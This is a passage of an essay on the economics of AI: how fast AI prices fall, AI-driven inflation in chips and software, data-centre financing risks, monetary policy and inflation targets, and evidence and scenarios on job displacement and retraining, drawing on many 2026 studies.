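In the GovAI conversation *Sam Altman and Bill Gale on Taxation Solutions for Advanced AI*, Altman said he expected the cost of intelligence to halve every 18 months or two years. In his February 2025 post *Three Observations*, he said the cost of using a given level of AI was falling much faster, about tenfold every year. He based this partly on the price per token, the word fragment by which companies charge for AI text.

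Zhu (2026), in *The Price of Intelligence*, tested how fast AI prices fell with 21,024 posted prices for 3,208 text and coding models. Companies rarely cut the price of a model that is already on sale. They release a better one at a similar price, so an index that follows each model separately records almost no change. Zhu therefore gave each model a capability score, estimated from its results on public tests, and fitted this equation:

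log(price) = constant + b × capability + month effect

The month effects measure how the price of a fixed level of capability changes over time. Between January 2025 and July 2026, the average posted price rose by about 7% a year, but the gain in capability was equivalent to a 44% price cut each year. The price of a fixed level of capability therefore fell by about 40% a year (1.07 × 0.56 = 0.60). The index that followed individual models fell by only 7%.

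A fall of 40% a year is close to the 37% implied by Altman's 18-month version of Moore's law, but the margin of error is wide, from 10% to 59%. Six of the ten tests that link older models to newer ones showed signs that newer models may have seen the questions in training. Without those six, the estimates are lower, at around 30% a year, and most are statistically consistent with no fall.

The decline was also uneven. Half of it came in two months of 2025, when cheap and capable new models appeared, and the index did not fall between January and July 2026. Zhu could not establish that the price of a completed task fell. A newer model may cost less per token but use more tokens per task, and the token counts came from a single measurement in the summer of 2026.

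Other researchers report much faster declines. Zhu cites an estimate by Emberson and Roodman of the research group Epoch AI that the cost of reaching a given level of performance has fallen about thirteenfold a year since 2023. Emberson and Roodman track the cheapest way to reach each level, while Zhu's index covers the whole range of models on sale. A customer content with 2023-level quality has therefore gained far more than one who always buys the newest model.

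### Memory chips, software and electricity

Carollo, Crane and colleagues (2026) found in *Artificial Intelligence and the U.S. Economy*, a Federal Reserve staff paper, that prices had risen for software and for direct inputs to data centres, such as memory chips. Together, these increases were large enough to raise the overall inflation rate. Any effect of AI on productivity was still small.

The table gives figures that O'Trakoun collected for the Richmond Fed, one of the Federal Reserve's regional banks, in *AI's Imprint on Prices and Inflation* (2026). Each rise was the largest since its series began.

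| | Rise over one year | Month in 2026 | Series begins |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chips and other electronic components, producer prices | 26.0% | April | 1984 |
| Computers and related equipment, producer prices | 7.8% | February | 1995 |
| Application software, producer prices | 8.5% | May | 1998 |
| Engineering for power and utility projects, producer prices | 7.3% | May | 2009 |
| Software and accessories, consumer prices | 14.5% | May | 1977 |

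The shortage has reached consumer prices. Horwich's *How is AI influencing interest rates?* (2026) reports that Apple raised the price of the iPad Air by 25% in June, and that Apple and Nintendo both blamed the cost of memory and storage. Electricity has had a smaller effect so far. The San Francisco Fed's *Data Center Boom Expected to Raise Electricity Component of PCE Inflation* (2026) estimates that data centres will add 0.04 to 0.13 percentage points to inflation in 2030, or nearly twice as much if wind and solar power grow slowly.

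Official figures overstate the rise in consumer software prices. Statisticians do not adjust these prices for quality, so when a company adds AI features and charges more, the whole increase counts as inflation. Until the August 2026 data, the software category also included memory sticks and other storage media, which may have caused about a quarter of its rise between November 2025 and March 2026.

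Even at face value, software added only about 0.15 percentage points to inflation in May, because it makes up little more than 1% of consumer spending. The war with Iran raised energy prices, and import tariffs also pushed prices up. Boston Fed research found that tariffs added half a percentage point to inflation excluding food and energy, even though affected firms absorbed much of the cost by producing more per worker (Reuters, *Boston Fed paper says strong productivity blunted tariff inflation impact*, 2026). AI is one of several causes of the inflation of 2026, and probably not the largest.

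The evidence that productivity lowers prices is better over longer periods. The St. Louis Fed's *Do Productivity Booms Push Down Prices?* (2026) found that producer prices rose more slowly in industries where productivity had grown unusually fast than in other industries. This agrees with the nineteenth-century evidence that technology mostly determines which prices fall furthest. A relative decline does not show whether the general price level will fall.

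### Why building raises prices first

A data centre adds to demand as soon as its owner orders the chips, but it adds to supply only after it opens and customers learn to use its services. In between, its owner competes with everyone else for memory, transformers, electricians and power. The same thing happened in the railway boom of the early 1870s. Steel rails were expensive because so many companies were laying track, and cheap freight did not reach the wheat trade until well afterwards.

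Suppliers could respond by building more factories, but that takes years. The Kansas City Fed's *Has the Investment Boom Expanded U.S. Productive Capacity?* found that almost all the growth in American capacity had been in computers, communications equipment and semiconductors, which make up about 3% of manufacturing output. Elsewhere, the AI boom had mainly led to higher prices and more imports. Alisdair McKay of the Minneapolis Fed, whom Horwich interviewed, thinks AI's early productivity gains are unlikely to make data centres easier to build.

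Expectations can also raise prices. The S&P 500 rose 80% between ChatGPT's launch in November 2022 and July 2026, and McKay estimates that American households spend about three cents a year of each extra dollar of share wealth. At that rate, the rise adds 0.5% to 1% of GDP to yearly spending, before AI has made the economy much more productive.

The Chicago Fed's *The AI Revolution and Monetary Policy* (2026) studies this effect with a simple economic model in which productivity grows one percentage point a year faster than usual for ten years. If the gains take people by surprise, costs and inflation fall, and the central bank should cut its interest rate by about 0.75 points. If everyone expects the gains, households try to spend their future income now, and the central bank should raise the rate by about 0.5 points. A bank that waits for inflation has to raise rates more later.

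Christopher Waller, a Federal Reserve governor, doubted that such wealth effects were large enough to matter. The result held when the economists added households that spend everything they earn and households that are slow to change their habits. But the basic model has no investment, so it leaves out the pressure that data centres put on prices.

Officials disagree about how long the pressure will last. Kevin Warsh, the Federal Reserve's chair, has argued that AI's benefits for supply justify low interest rates (Axios, *Fed officials warn AI's economic costs may arrive faster than benefits*, 2026), while several colleagues see clearer evidence of extra demand than of widespread productivity gains. Fed governor Lisa Cook expects higher prices in the near term and modest relief within a few years (Irwin, *Fed's Cook warns AI's inflationary pressure to continue in the near-term*, 2026). By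 October 2026, investors thought the Fed might raise rates in December (Almazora, *Fed officials flag AI boom as inflation driver before October vote*, 2026).

Warsh's side can point to output per hour, which has grown about 2.5% a year since 2023, compared with 1.1% before the pandemic. But Carollo and colleagues think this improvement mostly predates generative AI. A measure that also adjusts for how intensively firms use their workers and machines has been declining since 2024.

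### Who pays for the building, and what a collapse would do

Alphabet, Amazon, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle together spent about $200 billion on capital investment in 2024. Horwich reports that forecasters expect the figure to approach $1 trillion by 2027, a rise of about 70% a year. That would equal almost a fifth of current private investment in the United States. Total investment has hardly changed as a share of the economy, because high interest rates have held back housebuilding.

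In November 2025, Thompson wrote that the AI companies had mostly avoided debt. A year later, the Bank of England estimated that the largest cloud companies would issue more than $305 billion of AI-related bonds in 2026, more than double the 2025 figure. That is about 8% of all bonds from companies with good credit ratings, according to Dow Jones' *BOE Warns Scale and Breadth Of AI Financing Poses Threat* (2026).

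The Bank of England's *Financial Stability Report* of 26 November 2026 calls this financing "increasingly complex, circular and opaque". Financing is circular when, for example, a chipmaker invests in an AI company that uses the money to buy the chipmaker's chips. If the AI company fails, the chipmaker loses both its investment and a customer. The Bank thinks such links make trouble in one market more likely to spread to others. It also notes that AI investment has supported global growth and may be pushing up real interest rates.

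If lenders lost confidence, prices could fall for a reason unrelated to better technology. A company that could no longer sell bonds would cancel its orders. Suppliers that had expanded to meet demand would then compete for fewer customers, and the prices of goods such as memory chips could fall sharply. Shareholders would feel poorer and spend less, and workers on cancelled projects would lose their pay.

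As a rough illustration, suppose AI investment reached $1 trillion a year and then fell by half, as American railways' use of rails did after 1872. Spending would drop by $500 billion, about 1.6% of American GDP. Losing all the extra spending that share wealth supports could take away up to another 1% of GDP. Foreign suppliers would bear some of the loss, because the United States imports much of the equipment.

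Such a fall in prices would be a bad deflation and poor evidence that AI had made anything cheaper to produce. The crash could still lower the price of computing later, because whoever bought a bankrupt company's data centre at half its cost could charge less for using it, as second owners of steamships did. But chips go out of date much faster than rails, so the lower prices would not last as long.

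A central bank today could also do much more than anyone could in 1873, when the United States had none. It could lend to struggling banks and cut interest rates, and cheaper mortgages might revive the housebuilding that high rates have held back. Investment could recover much sooner than it did for the railways.

### Gold and the 2% target

Under the gold standard, a fall in prices could last until miners found more gold, but a central bank with an inflation target can respond within months. It cuts interest rates when prices rise too slowly, so that people borrow and spend more, and raises them when prices rise too fast.

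A fall in the price of some goods therefore need not become deflation. Wolman (2026), in *Relative Price Shocks and Inflation*, argues that a change in relative prices has only a temporary effect on inflation unless monetary policy makes it permanent. Suppose goods and services exposed to AI account for 20% of spending and get 10% cheaper every year. If other prices rise by x% a year, the target requires:

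0.20 × (−10) + 0.80 × x = 2

so x = 5. Haircuts, rents, meals and nursing would together have to rise by about 5% a year. Wages in those trades would probably rise quickly too, since labour is much of their cost.

Technology determines the gap between the two groups of prices, which is 15 percentage points in this example. Monetary policy determines how much prices rise or fall overall. If money grew more slowly, as it did under gold, the gap would be the same but every price would rise less or fall further. The table compares the 2% inflation target with a general price level that falls 2% a year, about the pace of the Long Depression. It also shows how a fixed debt changes over five years, measured in the goods the borrower sells.

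| | Inflation of 2% | Deflation of 2% |
|---|---|---|
| Prices of AI-exposed goods, per year | −10% | −14% |
| Other prices, per year | +5% | +1% |
| Debt burden after five years, seller of exposed goods | +69% | +113% |
| Debt burden after five years, seller of other goods | −22% | −5% |

The inflation target lightens the burden of debt for most borrowers and slows its growth for those in exposed trades. Borrowers gain less on new loans, whose interest rates already allow for expected inflation.

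The same arithmetic applies in reverse while data centres push prices up. If the goods they make scarce account for 5% of spending and their prices rise 15% a year, other prices can rise only 1.3% a year to keep inflation at 2%. Central banks usually ignore such a rise if they expect it to be brief, because squeezing the rest of the economy would put people out of work. Mary Daly, the president of the San Francisco Fed, warned that AI demand could spread beyond high-end chips before supply catches up (Brown and Irwin 2026, *SF Fed president*). The price rises could then last longer than the Fed would normally ignore.

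### Whose debts still get heavier

An inflation target covers the average price, but people pay their mortgages from their own incomes. For example, a self-employed bookkeeper might earn $60,000 a year and pay $18,000 on her mortgage. As software does more of the work, her fees might fall by 10% a year for three years, even though she keeps the same clients.

| | At the start | After three years |
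|---|---|---|
| Income | $60,000 | $43,740 |
| Mortgage payments | $18,000 | $18,000 |
| Share of income that goes on the mortgage | 30% | 41% |
| Left for everything else | $42,000 | $25,740 |
| What that buys, at the starting prices | $42,000 | $24,260 |

The bookkeeper is 42% poorer after paying her mortgage, although the central bank has met its inflation target every year. A colleague with no mortgage would be 31% poorer. Under deflation of 2% a year, with her fees falling by 14%, she would be 49% poorer. Meeting the target prevents only a small part of her loss, because most of it comes from the fall in her fees relative to other prices.

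The fall in some prices relative to others is the main part of the Long Depression that modern monetary policy does not remove. Silver coinage could have helped the Dakota farmer with the part of his loss that came from the general fall in prices, and the 2% inflation target already protects the bookkeeper from that kind of loss. But changing interest rates cannot make her clients pay the old fee for work that software does cheaply.

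The same AI software may also let her serve more clients. With 37% more, her income would return to $60,000, though that would still buy about 6% less than before. Whether she could find those clients depends on how much more bookkeeping people buy when it gets cheaper. Employees are less likely to have their pay cut by 10% a year, since employers avoid cutting money wages. They are more likely to miss out on raises or lose their jobs.

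The companies building AI may be among the most exposed debtors. A firm that borrows to buy chips and rents out computing owes fixed payments, while competition lowers the price of what it sells. If the price of a given quality of AI work fell 40% a year, as in Zhu's central estimate, work worth $100 would sell for $22 three years later. The firm can run better models on the same chips, so its income may not fall that far, and scarce chips may keep rents high for a time. But the steamship owners of 1873, who had also bought at the top of a boom, lost half their money when more efficient ships appeared.

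The AI boom may also raise costs for other borrowers. Low interest rates gave new borrowers some relief during the Long Depression, but the Bank of England's report describes higher borrowing costs in 2026 that leave some households with less money to spare. Energy prices and government debt also contribute to these higher costs.

### When an inflation target could fail

A central bank fights deflation mainly by cutting interest rates, and it can't cut them much below zero because savers can hold cash instead. In the Chicago Fed's model, each unexpected point of extra productivity growth calls for a cut of about 0.75 points. A bank that started at 3% would reach zero if annual productivity growth unexpectedly rose by four points, about 1.6 times the current American rate. A boom that large would be extraordinary, but a financial crash could also force rates to zero.

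When interest rates reach zero, a central bank can still buy bonds, and governments can spend more or give people money, but these tools work less reliably than rate cuts. Japanese consumer prices drifted downward for much of the time between the late 1990s and 2012, with interest rates close to zero. The decline averaged well under 1% a year, but it shows that deflation can still happen with a modern currency.

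Even if AI eventually lowered the cost of nearly everything, that would not by itself cause general deflation, although some people expect it to do so whatever central banks do. Suppose AI-exposed goods grew from 20% of spending to 80%, with the same 15-point gap between their price changes and those of other goods. A central bank could then meet its inflation target with the prices of exposed goods falling by 1% a year and other prices rising by 14%. Spending would have to grow fast enough to buy the larger output at those prices, but a central bank that issues its own money can increase spending without waiting for a gold discovery.

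The better argument for deflation is that if AI replaced a large share of paid work, income would shift from wage earners, who spend most of what they earn, to shareholders, who save more of theirs. Spending might then lag behind output even at an interest rate of zero. Horwich describes a version of this, a "jobless boom" in which unemployment holds down consumption. Deflation of this kind would require a much larger loss of work than anyone has measured so far, and governments would have to choose not to tax or borrow the idle savings and spend them.

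Most economists did not expect AI to lower inflation much in the short run. In a survey that GlobeSt (2026) reported in February, only 13% thought it would lower inflation by more than 0.2 points. The record rises in chip and software prices came later.

Savings from cheaper production might not reach consumers. Companies that face little competition can keep them, and a European Central Bank official quoted by Horwich warns that pricing algorithms tend to learn to charge more than competitive prices. But Horwich also cites European research in which inflation was lower in sectors where more firms had adopted AI. This is only a correlation, and firms may adopt AI fastest in sectors where costs were already falling.

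## AI and work: how fast jobs are displaced and where workers can go

American railways grew from about 53,000 miles of line in 1870 to more than 160,000 in 1890, or nearly 6% a year. They raised output more slowly. The economic historian Robert Fogel estimated in 1964 that if Americans had moved their freight by water and wagon, output in 1890 would have been less than 5% lower. Railways had been running for sixty years by then, so on this estimate they had added less than a tenth of a percentage point to annual growth. Fogel left out passenger travel and had to guess which canals Americans would have dug without railways, so the true figure could be a good deal higher.

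AI has reached its users much faster. *Canaries in the Coal Mine?* (Brynjolfsson, Chandar and Chen, 2026) cites surveys in which close to half of American workers use it. But using AI occasionally is different from handing work over to it. Late in 2025 only 18% of American firms used AI, though these firms employed 32% of workers. *Economic Scenarios for Transformative AI* (Korinek, Jones and colleagues, 2026) estimates that the tasks AI affected in mid-2026 made up 14% of all work. It assumes that people used AI for a tenth of those tasks, which would mean AI had a part in about 1.4% of the work in the economy.

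AI has improved faster than firms have adopted it. Between 2023 and 2024 the top score on a test of software engineering rose from 4.4% to 71.7%, and Carollo and colleagues cite an estimate that better algorithms triple models' efficiency each year. A railway company had to lay track before it could run a train, but a firm can buy access to a new model the day it is released. The firm still has to reorganize its work around the model, and most firms use AI lightly or not at all.

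### Which forecasts are gradual

Oxford Economics, a consultancy, forecasts in *The economic impact of AI* that AI will raise American productivity by about 3.5% over ten years, slowly enough to avoid a lasting rise in unemployment. Korinek and colleagues wrote their scenarios for a research institute at Anthropic, the company that develops the Claude models. In their modest scenario, output in 2030 is 1.6% higher than it would be without AI, which they describe as slightly above an estimate by the economist Daron Acemoglu.

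Their model divides American jobs into knowledge work (management, professional, sales and office), which employs 62% of workers, and all other jobs, which AI does not affect directly. For each scenario they chose how many tasks AI can do by 2030, how often people use it for them, how much time it saves and how much of the work it does alone. When AI does a task alone, the income from that task goes to capital owners. Some knowledge workers then have to find jobs elsewhere, and the harder it is to change occupation, the higher unemployment goes.

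| In 2030 | Modest | Substantial | Extreme |
|---|---|---|---|
| Yearly growth of output | 2.4% | 5.4% | 15.4% |
| Output compared with no AI | +1.6% | +8.3% | +32.4% |
| Share of all tasks in which people use AI | 4% | 12% | 30% |
| New tasks for people per 100 automated | 50 | 25 | 0 |
| Knowledge-work jobs since mid-2026 | −0.5% | −3.9% | −21.5% |
| Unemployment | 3.9% | 4.6% | 11.9% |
| Pay in knowledge work compared with no AI | +0.4% | −0.3% | −11.5% |
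| Pay in other jobs compared with no AI | +1.1% | +5.9% | +33.6% |
| AI used in half of knowledge work (rough extension) | about 2040 | late 2032 | early 2030 |

Korinek and colleagues attach no probabilities to the scenarios. They stop at 2030, mainly because they leave out robots. The last row extends their curves for AI's abilities and use past 2030 at the same rates.

The Oxford Economics forecast and the modest scenario are gradual, with changes spread over a decade or more. In the extreme scenario, which is not gradual, the labour needed for each unit of output would fall by about 14% in a single year, compared with 6–8% at the fastest-changing factory in Wright's report.

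The substantial scenario is harder to classify, because it counts as gradual only if adoption slows in the 2030s. AI would add more to output in about four years than Fogel thought railways had added in sixty, and growth would pass the 4.7% that the United States reached in 1999, at the height of the internet boom. Anthropic's *What will our economic future look like?*, a summary for general readers, ranks this scenario above both the internet and the railroad. Yet by 2030 people would still do four-fifths of knowledge work without AI, and unemployment would be at ordinary levels.

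### What the job figures show

American employers cut 6,000 jobs in November 2026, when economists had expected a gain of 90,000, according to PBS News' *U.S. hiring stalls as employers cut 6,000 jobs in November* (2026). The unemployment rate still fell to 4.0%, because about 178,000 people left the labour force. Rainey (2026), in *US Economy Lost Jobs in November, Unemployment Rate Dropped to 4%*, adds that the labour force had shrunk by a million over the year, and quotes an economist who considers the country close to full employment. Hourly pay had risen 3% over the year and prices 3.7%, so an hour's work bought slightly less than a year earlier. In the Long Depression, workers with steady jobs had flat money pay that bought more.

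None of these figures separates AI from everything else that affects hiring. Carollo and colleagues conclude that AI has had a small and somewhat mixed effect on employment, with some impact on early-career workers and a few narrow occupations. They think most of the transition is still to come.

The most detailed evidence on young workers comes from the payroll company ADP. Brynjolfsson and colleagues followed between 3.5 and 5 million employees a month at the same firms from 2021 to June 2026. They sorted occupations into five groups by how many of their tasks AI could do. From November 2022, when ChatGPT appeared, to June 2026, employment of 22- to 25-year-olds fell 11% in the two most exposed groups and grew 10% in the other three. Young workers' employment in the exposed groups was therefore 19% lower than if it had grown as fast as in the other three. The gap had been 15% a year earlier.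 Older workers showed no comparable gap.

Firms opened this gap mostly by hiring fewer young people. They laid off few and did not cut base pay. The decline was largest in occupations where people use AI mainly to automate tasks. In occupations where people use it mainly to help them work, employment was flat or rising, especially for experienced staff.

Brynjolfsson and colleagues do not claim that AI caused the gap between exposed and less exposed jobs. The two groups had also diverged at times before ChatGPT, especially during the pandemic. The gap shrinks after adjusting for the education each occupation requires, and it is larger in the ADP data than in national surveys. But it kept widening long after interest rates had peaked, and it remains when they leave out technology firms and computer jobs.

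Fairlie and Wu (2026), in *The Early Impacts of AI on Employment among Recent College Graduates*, studied the summer of 2026, the first in which they thought AI might be common enough at work to have visible effects. They compared graduates aged 22 to 25 with older graduates and with young people who had no degree. Unemployment among recent graduates did not rise significantly, even when they counted graduates who wanted a job but had stopped looking as unemployed.

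The two studies can both be right. A graduate who hoped to be a programmer but works in a restaurant counts as employed, although she is missing from the occupation exposed to AI. The government survey that Fairlie and Wu used also includes far fewer young workers than the payroll records, so a moderate rise in unemployment would be hard to detect. Brookings' *Research on AI and the labor market* considers the evidence inconclusive and claims of harm to particular groups premature. *What is really happening to jobs?*, from the Stanford institute SIEPR, takes the middle view that AI may explain part of the poor job market for new graduates.

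In the summer of 2026, YouGov surveyed 1,250 American workers for the sociologist Jeffrey Dixon. Only about 3% said they had lost a job to AI since 2023, while 6% had gotten a job that did not exist before AI and 9% had received a promotion they connected with it, according to SmarterArticles' *AI and the Jobs Never Posted* (2026). These figures leave out the people in the ADP study, who were never hired and so had no job to lose.

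### Why firms might automate too much

In February 2026 the payments company Block cut nearly half of its 10,000 staff. Its chief executive, Jack Dorsey, said AI had made many of the jobs unnecessary. In *The AI Layoff Trap*, Hemenway Falk and Tsoukalas (2026) ask why firms would keep replacing workers with AI if their workers are also their customers.

In one model, several identical firms sell to the same customers. Each can replace any share of its workers with AI, but each additional task is harder to automate than the last. Workers spend part of their pay on the firms' products, while the firms' owners spend nothing on those products. Wages are fixed, every firm knows all this, and a firm's output stays the same however much it automates.

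Suppose a worker costs $100 and AI does the same task for $30, so automating it saves $70. The displaced worker recovers 30% of the lost pay through a new job or benefits, and would have spent half of the remaining $70 on the firms' products. Each automated task therefore costs the firms as a group $35 in sales. If seven firms share that loss equally, the one that automates loses only $5, and its rivals lose the other $30.

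Suppose the cost of automating a task rises evenly from $0 for the easiest to $100 for the hardest. A firm acting alone automates until this cost reaches $65 ($70 − $5), so it replaces 65% of its workers. If the seven firms decided together, they would stop at $35 ($70 − $35) and replace 35%. Both workers and owners are worse off at 65% than at 35%. But a firm that holds back still loses sales because of its rivals' automation and also gives up its own savings, so voluntary restraint fails.

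Hemenway Falk and Tsoukalas compare several remedies. A universal basic income helps people live, but neither it nor a tax on profits changes what a firm gains from replacing one more worker. Giving workers shares in the firm narrows the gap but doesn't close it. Only a tax on each automated task closes it, and in the example that tax would be $30.

The size of the trap depends on how much of their pay displaced workers recover. Korinek and colleagues cite studies in which displaced workers who find new jobs earn 10–20% less than before. If all displaced workers quickly found jobs that paid 15% less, each automated task would cost the firms only $7.50 in sales. Firms would then automate 69% of tasks, slightly more than the 62.5% that would be best for them. If the new jobs paid more than the old ones, firms would automate too little.

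The basic model also leaves out two things that mattered in the Long Depression. In the model, customers do not buy more when production gets cheaper, whereas they did with steel and freight. Owners' profits also disappear from the firms' market, although in a whole economy the money goes to someone when owners spend or invest it, such as the builders of a data centre. Hemenway Falk and Tsoukalas find that the problem remains when they add higher output and spending by owners. A central bank or government could still make up for some of the lost demand, and employment figures do not yet show the widespread displacement that could set off the spiral.

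### When software competes for the new jobs

Fofanah (2026), in *Displacement Is Endogenous*, simulated a labour market with 300 people and 25 firms, each with eight jobs at the start. Firms add jobs when they expect to profit from them. People find openings slowly, while AI systems apply to five firms every period. Wages are fixed, and an AI system costs 70% as much as a person. A firm hires the cheapest applicant that is good enough, and dismisses a person if replacing them with AI would save more than the dismissal costs.

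The results depend mostly on demand elasticity.

| Demand elasticity | Rise in unemployment, in points | Jobs at the firms without AI | Jobs with AI | Share of jobs that AI takes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1.5 | 7.2 | 245 | 291 | 36% |
| 2 | 4.1 | 250 | 312 | 35% |
| 4 | 0.7 | 263 | 349 | 32% |
| 8 | 0.3 | 277 | 367 | 32% |

In the formula for nineteenth-century trades, an elasticity of demand above 1 was enough for employment to grow. Power looms made cloth cheaper, which created extra mill jobs that the looms could not fill. In Fofanah's market, AI can fill the new jobs too, and people lose work even at an elasticity of 2. AI takes about a third of all jobs whatever the elasticity, so firms have to grow by roughly a third before people are as well off as they were.

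AI that cost as much as a person did more harm than cheap AI, raising unemployment by 9.2 percentage points. At that price, firms dismissed nobody but expanded to only 277 jobs instead of 312. People lost the competition for openings, so laws against dismissal would not have helped them. Brynjolfsson and colleagues found a similar pattern among young workers.

Fofanah describes the parameters as stylised, so the percentages are not forecasts. The high elasticities are also doubtful for a whole trade. A single firm that cuts its price by 1% may sell 4% more because it wins customers from its rivals, but 25 firms cannot all win customers from one another. Nineteenth-century demand for cotton cloth had an elasticity of about 1, below every value in the table.

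### Budgets that depend on wages

Displaced workers need help from governments that raise much of their money by taxing work. Bismarck funded sick pay and pensions largely through contributions linked to wages, which European countries still rely on. Bastani, Graetz and colleagues (2026), in *AI, Automation, and Fiscal Pressure*, calculated what automation would do to the budgets of the 27 EU countries if tax rates stayed the same.

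In the EU, taxes take 37% of labour income and 19.6% of capital income, so governments collect €17.40 less when €100 moves from wages to profits. Bastani and colleagues assumed that AI automates 5% of tasks in the private economy and 2.5% in public services such as health and education, and that automating a task at first cuts its cost by a fifth. In their model, output grows by 12% and wages rise, but labour's share of income falls by about 4.5 percentage points. Multiplying that fall by the 17.4-point difference in tax rates gives a revenue loss of 0.8% of the economy's value added.

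If public services grow in line with demand, deficits rise by nearly 1% of value added. If governments hold services at their present level, deficits fall by 1.5% because the economy has grown and services have not. Services could grow by 7.3% without increasing deficits, but people would want them to grow by 11.3%.

In Anthropic's extreme scenario, labour's share of American income falls by 14.8 percentage points. With European tax rates, governments would lose tax revenue worth about 2.6% of value added, before paying any benefits to the unemployed. This is probably an underestimate, because Bastani and colleagues left out unemployment. A government could avoid the loss by taxing capital more, but capital moves between countries more easily than workers do.

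### Moving, emigrating and changing trades

A Prussian farm labourer in the 1890s could look for work in Berlin, emigrate to America or learn a new trade, because employers needed workers. Factories hired people with little training, and emigrants could go to America, whose farmers were outcompeting Prussia's in grain.

Emigration is the least promising of the three options for workers displaced by AI. A translator cannot avoid translation software by moving abroad, since companies sell it almost everywhere at once. Most rich countries also restrict immigration much more tightly than the United States did in the 1880s, when its main ban applied to Chinese labourers.

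Moving to a city doesn't help much either, because the exposed jobs are mostly office jobs and many of those are already in cities. Workers have to change occupation instead. In November 2026, American health care added 17,000 jobs, manufacturing 13,000 (helped by investment in AI) and construction 8,000. In Anthropic's scenarios, displaced workers would move into these kinds of work, but a marketing assistant needs training, and often a licence, to become a nurse or an electrician.

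Korinek and colleagues found that 19% of unemployed knowledge workers who got a job in 2010–19 took one outside knowledge work. The share was 28% for sales and office staff and 10% for managers and professionals. In August 2026, the researchers asked 10,980 American adults how long a worker displaced by AI would need to find a job in a new occupation. The typical answer was about eight months, while an ordinary job search takes about three.

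The China trade shock, the surge of Chinese goods into the United States from the 1990s, was a test of how easily American workers move. The economists David Autor, David Dorn and Gordon Hanson compared places whose factories competed with Chinese imports with places whose factories did not. They reported in 2013 that the exposed places lost manufacturing jobs and that wages there fell in other industries, but that their population hardly changed. Government payments rose but replaced only a small part of the lost earnings. By later estimates, Chinese imports eliminated 2 million or more jobs between 1999 and 2011, and many of the exposed places had not recovered by the late 2010s.

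The Prussian counties had responded to imported grain with about four times as much migration. American factory workers had less to gain from leaving, partly because housing in the fastest-growing cities was expensive and employers there often wanted degrees. Korinek and colleagues conclude that compensation for people who lose from a change mostly does not happen on its own.

The China shock is an imperfect guide to AI. It hit particular towns, where local shops also lost customers when a factory closed. AI affects the same occupations in every city, so the losses may be easier to spread, and office workers have more education on average than the factory workers had. But the China shock came while the national economy was creating millions of jobs, so a low national unemployment rate is poor evidence that displaced workers have recovered.

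### Whether AI will do the new work too

Workers who are ready to change trades still need jobs to move into. In the 1880s new machines created new work, such as nickel plating and running telephone exchanges. Economists call this reinstatement. According to Korinek and colleagues, Acemoglu and Pascual Restrepo estimated that new tasks in the United States roughly kept pace with automated ones from 1947 to 1987, but that from 1987 to 2017 only about half as many tasks were created as were automated.

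The slowdown came before generative AI, so AI starts from a weaker position than earlier machines did. In the modest scenario, the recent ratio continues, and people get one new task for every two that AI automates. The ratio falls to one for every four in the substantial scenario, and in the extreme scenario people get no new tasks.

Schneider and Vipond explain that displaced workers might find no new jobs if machines outcompeted people at every kind of work, including the work that machines create. A plough factory needed clerks and salesmen because ploughs could not do their jobs. An AI company also needs people to label data and check that its products obey the law, but AI may learn to do these jobs as well. Anthropic (2026) wrote in a June policy framework that AI may become "a general substitute for human labor".

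If that happened, people could still find work, but the cost of AI would limit their wages. An employer who can buy a task from an AI system for $5 will not pay a person $20 for it, unless the customer wants a person. The limit could fall quickly. Epoch AI's researchers estimate that the cost of reaching a given level of performance has fallen about thirteenfold a year since 2023, and even Zhu's index, which fell much more slowly, dropped by about 40% a year. A shortage of chips or electricity could keep the limit higher for a time.

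AI has created some new work so far. In Dixon's survey, twice as many people had found a job that AI created as had lost one to AI. His figures are rough, because 3% of his 1,250 respondents is fewer than forty people, and they are little help in judging how long such jobs will last. Schneider and Vipond mention a poll in which 35–40% of leading economists agreed that AI would increase long-term unemployment, a large minority given that the profession had mostly stopped worrying about the question.

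### The case that there will be enough work

The Cambridge economist Diane Coyle argues in *Why we won't live in an 'AI economy'* (Bennett School of Public Policy, 2026) that a technology stops driving the economy once it becomes cheap. Between the mid-nineteenth century and the end of the twentieth, the working time needed to pay for an hour of good reading light fell from three hours to under half a second. Everyone depends on electricity, but generating it makes up only about 2% of the British economy, and printing makes up about 0.5%. People spent what they saved from cheaper printing on other things, so printing did not become the main source of growth, as a monk copying books in 1450 might have expected it to.

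On this view, if AI makes much office work nearly free, people will spend a larger part of their income on what remains scarce. Coyle expects the scarce things to be trust, human company and handmade goods. The nineteenth-century grain trade offers some support, since jobs grew in trades that sold things other than bread.

Korinek and colleagues' scenarios include the same mechanism, because they assume that tasks complement one another, so making one cheaper raises demand for the others. If architects can produce designs and permits in a day, more clients will want buildings, and demand for builders will rise. In the extreme scenario, workers outside knowledge work earn a third more than they would without AI. These workers include care assistants, cooks and electricians, many of whom gained little from earlier computer technology.

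How much workers gain overall depends on how quickly firms can build more machines. In the extreme scenario, the average wage is 9% lower than without AI if the supply of capital responds slowly, because the owners of scarce chips take most of the benefit. It is 10% higher in the main version, where supply responds faster, and 30% higher if firms can add capital without limit at the normal rate of return. Economists usually expect this last case to hold in the long run, because people can always build more machines, but the shortages of 2026 show that it does not hold yet.

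Even in the extreme scenario, the country could afford to compensate knowledge workers, because the gain in output is nearly three times what they lose. A transfer of about 9% of GDP, roughly the size of Social Security and Medicare combined, would keep their income where it would have been without AI, and everyone else would still be more than 20% better off. No government has ever made a transfer of that size because of a new technology, so whether it happens depends on politics.

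Some evidence already supports the optimists. Experienced workers in exposed occupations have kept their jobs, and employment has grown in some occupations where AI mainly assists people. Several economists who reviewed the Anthropic scenarios doubted that exposed occupations would shrink at all. Cheaper legal advice or software might attract many new buyers, as cheaper steel did. If so, office workers would not need to retrain as electricians, and Fofanah's higher elasticities would be the more realistic ones.

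Coyle's argument is more convincing about what people will buy than about who will get the work, because AI, unlike electricity, may learn to do some of the jobs that come after it. Displaced workers also need something to live on while new trades grow, as the English stocking knitters did.

Much of the argument therefore depends on how fast jobs are displaced. By Anthropic's figures for the substantial scenario, about 2.5 of every 100 American workers have to leave knowledge work between 2026 and 2030. By 2030, 1.8 of them have found other jobs and 0.7 are still looking. Korinek and colleagues consider this costly, but think the American labour market has absorbed shifts of this size before.

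## Political reactions to AI up to December 2026

Americans began to fear AI before many of them had lost jobs to it. In 2026, 79% expected AI to reduce the number of jobs in the country within ten years, according to Gallup's *Americans Cool Toward AI* (2026). In Dixon's survey that summer, about 3% of workers said they had lost a job to AI. Railroad workers in 1877, by contrast, went on strike after their pay had fallen.

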